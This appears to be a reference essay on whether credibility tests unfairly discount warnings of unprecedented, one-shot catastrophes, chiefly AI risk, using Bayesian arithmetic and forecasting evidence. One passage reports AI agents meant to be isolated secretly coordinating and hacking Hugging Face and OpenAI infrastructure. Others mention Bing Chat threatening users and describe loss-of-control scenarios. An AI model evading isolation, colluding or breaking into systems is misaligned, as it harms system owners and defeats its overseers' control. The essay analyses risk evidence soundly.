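# Do credibility tests for catastrophe warnings unfairly penalize unprecedented, one-shot risks?

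## The three demands and the kind of risk they are applied to

A credibility test is a condition that a warning, or whoever gives it, must meet before people will take the warning seriously. People who warn of catastrophe usually face three. The *track-record test* requires that they, or earlier warnings of the same kind, have been right before. *Near-term falsification* requires that the warning imply predictions that observers could disprove well before the catastrophe. The third test is a *settled bet*, a wager on the disputed outcome that the winner can collect whichever side is right.

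People apply the same tests to economists and election pundits, mostly without controversy. The tests become a problem when a warning concerns an event that has never happened and could happen only once. Such a warning can be true and still fail all three, because nobody has a record of forecasting these events correctly, the event itself may be the first clear test of the claim, and the winner of the bet may not be alive to collect.

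Most of the current argument is about advanced AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 percent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure not unreasonable. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which recounts the episode, complains that hardly any journalist asked where such claims come from. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called the warnings prophecies with no technical basis and said people had been making them since the early 2000s. Townhall reported his interview in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026).

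Sankar's charge has a well-known predecessor. On 6 June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in defence of AI on his firm's site, a16z (word count from Guzman (2023), *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). Some argue that society must take precautions because nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe. Andreessen calls that position "non-scientific" and asks its defenders what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says their usual reply is only that he cannot prove a catastrophe won't happen.

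Andreessen's questions differ more than they appear to. The hypothesis that a machine far more capable than people will escape their control is testable in the plain sense that someone could build the machine and see. Andreessen presumably wants a stricter test, one that people could run and survive, which is what "near-term falsification" means here. His question about the danger zone requires less. A person could answer it with a list of warning signs and still not name any result that would make them drop the warning.

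Andreessen also applies the track-record test to a whole class of warnings. He writes that electric light, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic, and that belief in an AI apocalypse resembles the millenarian movements of Western religious history. He concedes that a panic can be about a real problem. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes the historical case with larger fears. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each supposed to end civilization, and none has. The essay also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately.

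Others look at the individual forecaster's record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting human extinction from AI, so even an excellent record can't show that a forecaster's estimate is reliable. Records can also count against sceptics of AI catastrophe. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander challenges one such sceptic, the psychologist Steven Pinker, over his doubts since 2019 about how far language models would improve.

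The economist Bryan Caplan stated the betting demand in its general form in Econlib's *What a Bet Shows*. He wrote that readers should stop following pundits who refuse to bet, just as they would ignore a self-proclaimed tennis champion who had never played a public match. He has since found two pessimists willing to bet on the end of the world by 2030, and he describes the more recent bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026).

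### Unprecedented, irreversible, one-shot

The extreme case in these disputes is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) gave several reasons why ordinary risk management breaks down for such catastrophes. Two of these reasons are different but often appear together in later writing. The first is that people cannot learn from their errors, because they would have no chance to do so afterwards. The second is that people have never witnessed such a disaster, so they may find it hard to take one seriously.

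This section distinguishes three properties of risks. A risk is *unprecedented* if no event of that kind has ever occurred, so nobody can count how often such events happen. It is *irreversible* if no later effort can undo the damage. It is *one-shot* if the first occurrence leaves no chance to recover, learn and try again.

A risk can be one-shot for a person without being one-shot for a society. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal), and his example of a personal, terminal risk is a fatal car crash. The driver who dies gets no second attempt, but other people have learned from a great many crashes and changed cars, roads and laws. Irreversible harm makes a risk one-shot for a society only when it reaches everyone who could have learned from it.

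| Case | Unprecedented? | Irreversible? | One-shot for humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Yes, in its main features | Largely repairable | No |
| Fatal car crash | No | Yes, for the victims | No |
| Impact of a very large asteroid | Never seen by humans, but its frequency can be estimated | Yes | Yes, if the asteroid is large enough |
| Loss of control of a very capable AI | Yes | Yes, if the warnings are right | Disputed |

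The break-in was the first accident of its kind, but its victims were still able to learn from it. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that the company OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI had never anticipated such coordination and noticed nothing until Hugging Face got in touch, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. In June, no one could have looked up how often such events happen, but by August people were there to study this one.

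An accident can also be new and deadly without being one-shot. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA had never lost a shuttle in flight. With no losses to count, estimates of the danger varied widely. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recalls from the official inquiry that NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The seven deaths were irreversible, but the shuttle programme flew again after an inquiry and a redesign of the booster.

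Asteroids are the most instructive case because they pose a one-shot risk whose probability can be usefully estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how an impact's frequency varies with its energy, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that no one has ever seen. They add that data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics give a rough idea of how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. The chance of extinction is lower, since he thinks that would probably take a body of 3 to 10 km.

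We can estimate the risk of a catastrophe no one has witnessed if there are smaller events of the same kind to count and a reliable rule for scaling up from them. AI lacks such a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the unknowns in AI lie in technological progress and governance, where nobody has anything like the physics of asteroid impacts. So even if the July 2026 break-in was a smaller version of an AI catastrophe, we can't reliably scale up from it to estimate the risk of a larger one.

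Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. If the system were capable enough to stop them from regaining control, the event would be unprecedented and irreversible. Part of the dispute is whether AI really allows only one try.

Human extinction is also a special case because only survivors can count past extinctions, so they will find none however high the risk was. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* concludes that estimates have to come from indirect evidence. For the same reason, an unbroken record of survival is much weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely than an unbroken record of safe flights is that an airline is safe.

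### Base rates and alarms

To estimate how likely a fire is tonight in a kitchen with a smoke detector, we can look at past nights in similar kitchens. Those nights are the *reference class*, the set of past cases we compare with a new case to estimate its probability. If fire broke out on 1 night in 10,000 (an invented figure), that share is the *base rate*.

Now suppose the detector sounds on 95 percent of nights with a fire and, because of burnt toast, on 1 percent of nights without one. The *likelihood ratio* of the alarm is how probable the alarm is if there is a fire, divided by how probable it is if there is none:

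0.95 / 0.01 = 95

Multiplying the odds of a fire before the alarm by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The odds were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm and are 95 to 9,999 after it, which is a probability of a little under 1 percent. Counting nights gives the same answer, because in 10,000 nights the detector will sound about once for a fire and about 100 times for toast.

A likelihood ratio of 95 is strong evidence, but the alarm is still almost certainly wrong. Sensible people get out of bed anyway, because acting on a false warning (a *false alarm*) takes two minutes, while failing to act on a true one (a *miss*) may mean losing the house.

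The household could also turn the sensitivity down, which raises the *threshold*, the strength of evidence at which the detector sounds. Suppose it now sounds in 60 percent of fires and on 0.1 percent of other nights. The likelihood ratio rises to 600 and the false alarms fall from about 100 to about 10, but the detector now misses four fires in ten. The better setting depends on how bad a fire is compared with a broken night's sleep, and we cannot learn that by measuring the detector.

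People rarely disagree about the reference class for kitchens, but rarer events could fit several. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who replied that one could still treat the exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, all of which have happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor think this method does not extend to AI. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but in their view none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They acknowledge that this is a matter of degree.

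If they are right, we have no base rate for an AI catastrophe. We can still use a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation would be if the warning were true than if it were false. This ratio determines how far to move from a starting probability, though the starting probability remains in dispute.

### Two meanings of "unfair"

Someone who calls a credibility test unfair to unprecedented, one-shot risks may be making either of two complaints.

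One way the test could be unfair is that it does not tell true warnings from false ones. A smoke detector with a dead sensor that goes off at random is as likely to sound on a quiet night as during a fire. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so its silence is no evidence that there is no fire. Similarly, if true warnings about one-shot risks fail the track-record test as often as false ones do, failing it is no evidence that a warning is false. This is a question about evidence, and the answer depends on how true and false warnings would each fare on the test. The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to it.

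The other complaint is that the test works but its pass mark is too high for what is at stake. People who agree on every likelihood ratio can still disagree about where to set the pass mark if they differ over how bad a missed catastrophe would be or how much harm a false alarm would do.

The remedies also differ. A dead sensor has to be replaced, because a more sensitive setting will not fix it. Similarly, a warner who appeals to the eight billion lives at stake has given no reason to think that a failed test was uninformative, and a sceptic who points to the failed test has not shown how much evidence the danger called for. Andreessen's essay raises both kinds of objection. Its claim that the hypothesis cannot be tested is about evidence, while its remark that some believers would go as far as airstrikes on data centres is about the harm a false alarm could do.

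Price, a philosopher, argues almost entirely from the consequences of being wrong. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between an emergency room, which accepts many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. By that reasoning, the bar for taking a possible extinction seriously should be very low, and the bar for dismissing it very high. He says anyone who finds this unfair to the sceptics has failed to grasp a basic principle of risk management.

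Narayanan and Kapoor also want a lopsided burden of proof, but they put it on the people who warn, who must justify their probabilities because they are asking governments to restrict what others may do. Price's court analogy seems to support them, since the high bar in criminal trials exists to prevent the state from restricting people's freedom on a false charge. But Narayanan and Kapoor are counting the liberties lost to a false alarm rather than the lives lost to a missed catastrophe, which are Price's concern.

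## When failing a test is evidence against a warning

The complaint that credibility tests cannot tell true warnings of one-shot risks from false ones rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Only a warning that has precedents, or that implies outcomes people can observe early, can pass the tests.
2. True warnings of one-shot risks usually have neither.
3. A test that true and false warnings fail at nearly the same rate carries almost no information.
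4. So when a warning of a one-shot risk fails the tests, nobody should believe it any less.

Some invented numbers illustrate the arithmetic in Step 3. Suppose that 70 percent of true warnings and 10 percent of false warnings about repeatable hazards, such as floods or unsafe bridges, pass the test. Then 30 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones fail, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is 0.30 / 0.90, or 0.33. Now suppose that only 5 percent of true warnings and 4 percent of false warnings about one-shot risks pass. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.95 / 0.96, or 0.99. The last column of the table shows how a failure changes the estimate of someone who initially gave the warning a 20 percent chance of being true.

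| Invented example | True warnings that pass | False warnings that pass | Likelihood ratio of a failure | 20 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable hazard | 70% | 10% | 0.33 | 7.7% |
| One-shot risk | 5% | 4% | 0.99 | 19.8% |

With these numbers, a pass would also be weak evidence that a warning about a one-shot risk is true, since 0.05 / 0.04 is only 1.25. But a pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure. If 5 percent of true warnings and 0.5 percent of false ones passed, a failure would still have a ratio of about 0.95, while a pass would have a ratio of 10. Someone can therefore give little weight to failures on such a test and still take a rare pass seriously.

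When a warning about a repeatable hazard fails all three tests, each failure may count as separate evidence against it. If the failures were independent, the combined ratio would be 0.33 cubed, or about 0.04. But if a warning fails all three because the event has no precedent, the second and third failures add little evidence to the first.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) give a reason to think that true and false warnings about AI would fail the same credibility tests, while taking no position on whether the risk is real. They examine a common argument for extinction, that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead an AI to wipe out humanity. Nobody should test this claim directly unless they are already confident that it is false, and indirect experiments typically require more powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one. They therefore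 turn to theory and ask what a model would have to contain to help anyone judge the argument. The AI in the model must be able to take apart nearly anything and have realistic ways around its restrictions, and humans must be able to die out. A model that just gives the AI one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" isn't enough. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve, and they conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind the risk, whether or not the danger exists.

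They also allow that researchers could split the question into parts and study each with a manageable model. This matters for step 2, the most vulnerable part of the argument. If 40 percent of true warnings and 10 percent of false ones passed tests on those parts, 60 percent of true warnings and 90 percent of false ones would fail. A failure would then have a ratio of 0.67 and would count against a warning.

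The space shuttle provides a real example of a weak test. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, say that *Challenger*'s nine successful launches before it exploded contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. If the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per launch, as NASA engineers estimated, the chance of nine safe launches in a row was 91 percent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance was almost 100 percent. The likelihood ratio between the two estimates was therefore about 0.91, so the nine safe launches gave little reason to abandon the engineers' figure.

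Casper and colleagues make a policy version of the unfairness argument. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on AI risks, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect certain risks, and that delaying transparency rules also delays the evidence. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on why. Missing evidence counts against a warning only to the extent that someone would have found and published it if the warning were true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and historical experience as evidence for policymakers, as well as observed harms. A warning about an unprecedented risk could at least be tested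 against those other kinds of evidence.

### Back to the starting probability

Even if all four steps hold, they only stop a warning from losing credibility. Someone who gave it a 20 percent chance of being right, or a one in a million chance, stays near that estimate. How low people should start with doomsday claims is a separate dispute that the unfairness argument can't settle.

Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, argues that estimates of AI risk vary so much because the risk is hard to analyse, so evidence and arguments can move people only so far from where they began. He suspects that some worried people begin near 50 percent. They ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as though they needed evidence to lower the probability. He starts with a low probability and wants others to give him reasons to raise it.

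A sceptic can also go wrong by treating the lack of knowledge as reassurance. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the fallacy as inferring "it will be fine" from "nobody can know how this will go". He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen's 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen argues that nobody foresaw the consequences of the printing press at its start, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many.

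Alexander considers three readings of this. One is that things rarely kill humanity, so without strong arguments we should stay at that low base rate. Alexander asks what we would say about a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, for which nobody has a base rate. Possible substitutes differ widely. About a hundred major inventions since agriculture have not killed humanity, which suggests a rate near 0 percent. On Alexander's rather loose account of human evolution, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times and wiped it out each time, which suggests a rate near 100 percent.

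If the point is that extinction is only one of a hundred scenarios, that doesn't give it a 1 percent chance. Anyone can add scenarios to the list, such as aliens who want uranium or converts, without making the starship any safer. The remaining possibility is that an unproven scenario counts as having no chance at all. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did.

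The label fits part of Cowen's essay. He says the risk shouldn't impress us much because it is on a par with other distant possibilities, but he doesn't explain why they are on a par. He also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is an odd forecast for a radical agnostic. But ignorance isn't his only reason for going ahead. He also argues that the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, that AI could help with other existential risks, and that waiting might mean a Chinese version of the same problem, and the starship example doesn't address any of these arguments.

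Cowen also argues that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything fits together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become pessimistic. Alexander's three readings leave this point out. If people would become pessimistic whether or not the danger was real, a convincing story of doom has a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than it seems. It should then change our starting probability less, and Cowen gives no figure for that probability.

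Alexander's rule for total uncertainty is to assign 50 percent, which works for his example of a yes-or-no question in nonsense words. The rule doesn't work for AI, because extinction, survival under AI control and survival under human control can't each have a 50 percent chance. But Alexander doesn't use it to get his own estimate of a 33 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. He says he reached that number by thinking about the question at length, and he asks Cowen to give his own number and argument.

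### Who bears the burden of proof

Cowen thinks the burden is on people who worry about AI risk to make a more convincing case, according to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky had emailed him about the narrower question of when transformative AI would arrive. In the email, which Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky described several of the analyses behind his view as mainly rebuttals of the idea that his claim faces "a giant burden of proof".

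Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, had already set out the argument at length. He was then co-CEO of the funder Open Philanthropy, which produced four of the reports he relied on. By transformative AI he means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. His first reaction to forecasts of it was that they were too wild to believe without very good arguments, and he tried to work out what justified that reaction. He suspects that people who react this way usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it improbable. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, for example, we think of all the start-ups that weren't. That gives the claim a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to raise that probability enough to accept the claim.

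We can measure that burden as a likelihood ratio. Karnofsky gives a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in human history. If civilization lasts for billions of years, an arbitrary century has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. He raises this to about 1 in 1,000, arguing that a stable galaxy-wide civilization, if one ever comes, will plausibly begin within the next thousand centuries. Getting from 1 in 1,000 to even 15 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 180. He concedes that a burden remains, and points to other signs that the present is unusual, such as an economy that has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

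Another of Karnofsky's starting points is much more favorable to the warning. One of the Open Philanthropy reports forecast artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The method resembles estimating the chance of a sunrise tomorrow from the number of past sunrises. Because the effort was only about 65 years old in 2021, the coming decades would contain a large share of all the work ever done on it, and the report's best guess was a 20 percent chance of success by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimate for transformative AI by then was about two-thirds. Moving from 20 percent to two-thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8.

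The claims differ, but much of the gap between 8 and 180 comes from what we choose to count. Neither starting point is a probability of catastrophe. Transformative AI could arrive on Karnofsky's schedule and go well, so anyone who accepts his dates still needs arguments that people would lose control of the AI and fail to recover.

Near the end of the essay, Karnofsky comes close to the unfairness argument. He distrusts very general rules, such as refusing to believe anyone who says their cause is hugely important, or any claim without a robust expert consensus behind it. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and such rules would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't, unless they had overwhelming evidence. This is a good objection to treating the rules as infallible, but a weaker one to using them at all, because people in every other century would get the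 right answer. How informative a rule is depends on how often it rejects true claims and how often it rejects false ones, and Karnofsky discusses only the true ones. Whether one grave error outweighs a great many needless alarms is a separate question, about how credible a warning must be before we act on it.

### Untestability as evidence

So far, being untestable has not counted for or against a warning. It does count against a warning if false warnings are more likely to be untestable than true ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of false warnings and 20 percent of true ones are untestable. Learning that a warning is untestable then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, and someone who gave the warning a 20 percent chance of being true should lower that to about 6 percent.

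We can't get numbers like these from logic alone. If the claim that AI will destroy humanity is untestable, so is its denial, and untestability can't count against both. The evidence has to come from how people produce warnings and which ones survive.

Garfinkel describes one way this could happen without any dishonesty. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably give it a 10 percent chance of causing disaster by default. If they can study it properly, they have about a 90 percent chance of becoming less worried. They therefore stop worrying about most of the risks they can analyse and keep worrying about the ones they can't. He contrasts climate change, where researchers have reasonably well-validated models and records of past temperature changes, with misaligned AI, where he saw mostly loose analogies, ambiguous concepts and the behaviour of systems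 that play video games. AI agents have since done far more alarming things, as the July 2026 break-in showed. He suggests that the community's particular worry about AI might mostly reflect how hard the risk is to analyse.

This kind of filtering does not lower the probability that an untestable warning is true. If there are 100 warnings, 10 true and 90 false, and half of each group is testable, people can test those and discard the 45 false ones. The untestable warnings are still 5 true and 45 false, so each still has a 10 percent chance of being true. They look less credible only in comparison with the 5 testable warnings that people have confirmed. Garfinkel himself says it can be perfectly coherent to worry most about AI, because people who can't think clearly about a risk also can't rule out that thinking more clearly would worry them more.

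The probability does fall if people make false warnings untestable. Suppose the people behind 30 of the 45 refuted warnings reissue them without the dates and details that proved wrong. There are now 75 false untestable warnings and still 5 true ones, so the chance that any one of them is true drops from 10 percent to about 6 percent. The same thing happens if people who invent or exaggerate dangers make them untestable from the beginning. This selection could also justify ranking speculative risks below others as a class, an idea of Narayanan and Kapoor's that AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects.

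People who warn of one-shot risks can fairly object that the ratio of 0.25 mixes all kinds of warnings together. Most true warnings are about hazards that recur, so most of them are testable. Among one-shot risks, perhaps 90 percent of true warnings and 95 percent of false ones are untestable, which gives a ratio of 0.95. But a sceptic can reply that false warnings are more likely than true ones to be about one-shot risks, because nobody can refute such warnings in time. In that case, the claim that a risk is one-shot is already evidence against the warning, and learning that the warning is untestable adds little. Someone who starts with a low probability because most doomsday claims are false has probably counted this evidence once, and shouldn't count it again.

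Garfinkel's evidence that false warnings drift this way is a correlation between how much people worry about various risks and how hard the risks are to analyse, but his filter would produce that correlation without any drift. A proper study would begin with a list of warnings recorded at the time, because the ones we remember are a skewed sample. Researchers would score each warning for testability without knowing how it turned out, then compare the true warnings with the false ones. They could do this only for hazards that people survive, such as dangerous drugs or weak dams, and would have to assume that people who warn of human extinction behave in much the same way.

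Drift toward untestable claims is easier to see when we follow a single warning through its revisions. If a predicted date passes without a catastrophe, the warning's proponents may become less confident, or they may drop the date and stay just as confident, which would suggest drift. It also matters when the reason for being untestable appeared. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a direct test of AI extinction might kill everyone. This problem follows from the hypothesis, so it was there from the day someone first proposed it. If a warning's proponents discover that nobody can test it only after it has failed a test, we have good reason to trust it less.

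## What a forecaster's track record can show

The track-record test works only if we can tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and one forecast is seldom enough to do that. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 percent chance may have been right about the chance even if the day stays dry. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts and average the scores.

### How scoring works

The most common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Our forecaster scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

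A forecaster's *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it stays dry.

Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 percent, her expected score worsens to 0.25.

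The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most when a rare event happens. A forecaster who gave the event a 1 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance has a score of almost exactly 1, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. A forecaster who said zero gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and her average stays there however good her later forecasts are.

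Scores also depend on which questions people answer. A forecaster who knows the exact probability expects a Brier score of 0.21 on an event with a 70 percent chance, but about 0.05 on one with a 5 percent chance. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that someone with an average score of 0.16 therefore has an incentive to skip every question whose probability lies between 20 and 80 percent, even if she knows that probability exactly. The public forecasting site GJ Open partly avoids the problem by ranking people on how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

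### Carrying skill over to a new kind of question

Some people forecast better than others. In tournaments funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, researchers identified *superforecasters*, generalists with high measured accuracy on short-range questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.146 for their pooled forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular participants. It also notes that superforecasters were only about 1.5 percent of a self-selected group, and that tournament organisers write unusually clear-cut questions.

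In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would become more worried about aliens. She forecasts elections well because she has polls and past results and finds out soon after each vote where she went wrong, but she has no comparable data or feedback for alien landings.

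A track record is evidence of how accurate a forecaster will be on a new question only to the extent that she can again rely on whatever made her accurate before. Someone who has learned not to say 90 percent when she should say 60, for example, may keep that habit when she makes forecasts about AI. But the habit can't make up for missing evidence, and nobody has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction.

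Narayanan and Kapoor accept track records as evidence in forecasting AI milestones, such as when a system will reach a given score on a test. People have made many such forecasts and seen the results, so skill at forecasting earlier milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting later ones. A good record would support a forecaster's view on when very capable AI will arrive, but it would give much less support to their view on whether people will lose control of it.

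### Forecasters F and G

Even if skill carried over perfectly, it would still be hard to use a track record to check an estimate of a very unlikely event. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know every true probability, and F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1 percent, in which case she reports 1 percent. She therefore overestimates a one-in-a-million event ten-thousandfold.

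How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95 percent chance of outscoring G? Their answer is on the order of a hundred million under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. In the derivation, ε stands for G's floor, which is 0.01 here:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of all questions.
2. On those questions, F's expected advantage is roughly of size ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score.
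3. Averaged over all questions, the advantage shrinks to about ε² and ε³.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. Over N questions, the luck in an average score is therefore about √(0.1/N).
5. F stands out only when the luck is much smaller than her advantage. That requires N to be around 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

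With ε = 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹². Both are order-of-magnitude estimates because the derivation leaves out constant factors. With the constants included, the logarithmic figure is about 2 billion.

Most of that number comes from having F and G answer different questions, so that one of them may simply draw a luckier set. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 percent of them and the luck there cancels out. For an event with a true probability p below ε, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is close to

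p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

Averaged over all questions, this is ε²/4. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. For F to be ahead with 95 percent probability, her expected lead has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of that lead, which gives

N ≈ 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

The Brier score needs a similar number of questions, about 80,000. These figures are approximate because so few events decide the result. Of 108,000 questions, about 1,080 concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, and only about five of those events happen. F scores worse than G on those five and slightly better on each of the others.

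Even a hundred thousand questions, a thousandth of a hundred million, would take someone about 300 years to answer at one a day. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about ordinary track records, but they go too far in saying that nobody could detect this kind of error empirically. An organiser could ask only about rare events, and if all the true probabilities lay between 0 and 1 percent, about 1,100 shared questions would be enough. The organiser would still have to find those questions and argue that skill at forecasting rare bankruptcies, for example, is some evidence of skill at forecasting AI risks.

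Narayanan and Kapoor use F and G against people who give high estimates of the risk from AI. But if nobody can tell the two records apart, F can't use hers to show that her lower figures are right. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.4 percent and an AI researcher who puts it at 3 percent may both have excellent records, and neither record would look noticeably different if that person's estimate were ten times too high.

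They add that forecasters receive a severe penalty for underestimating rare events, but that penalty comes only after such an event happens, and human extinction would leave nobody to apply it. Imagine a forecaster H who says one in a million whenever the true probability is below 1 percent. Until one of those events happens, H has a slightly better score than F. With questions spread evenly as before, such an event happens about once in 20,000 questions.

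Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the severity of this penalty that a forecaster who is unsure should report the high end of her range, and they count this among the reasons that estimates of AI risk may be inflated. Suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million. Her best report is the average, about 0.5 percent, which looks close to the high end. But 0.5 percent is also the probability that follows from her beliefs, so she hasn't inflated anything by reporting it, although a reader who sees only the number won't know how unsure she was.

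### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists estimate the chances of various disasters. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading one another. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years.

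The table combines the overall estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the AI estimates that Hadshar published jointly with the institute. The specialists in the AI rows are AI specialists only.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
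| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

Four months of argument barely changed these views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. They think it fits better with people trying to confirm what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

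Scott Alexander gives a less psychological explanation in *The Extinction Tournament*. The groups gave similar answers where they had good past data, such as on global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. He also quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

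The specialists may not have been typical of their fields either. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement long concerned with existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

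Another commenter cited a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that he expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants. Nobody had tested that, so it isn't clear how much the 3 percent and 0.38 percent estimates depended on the form of the question.

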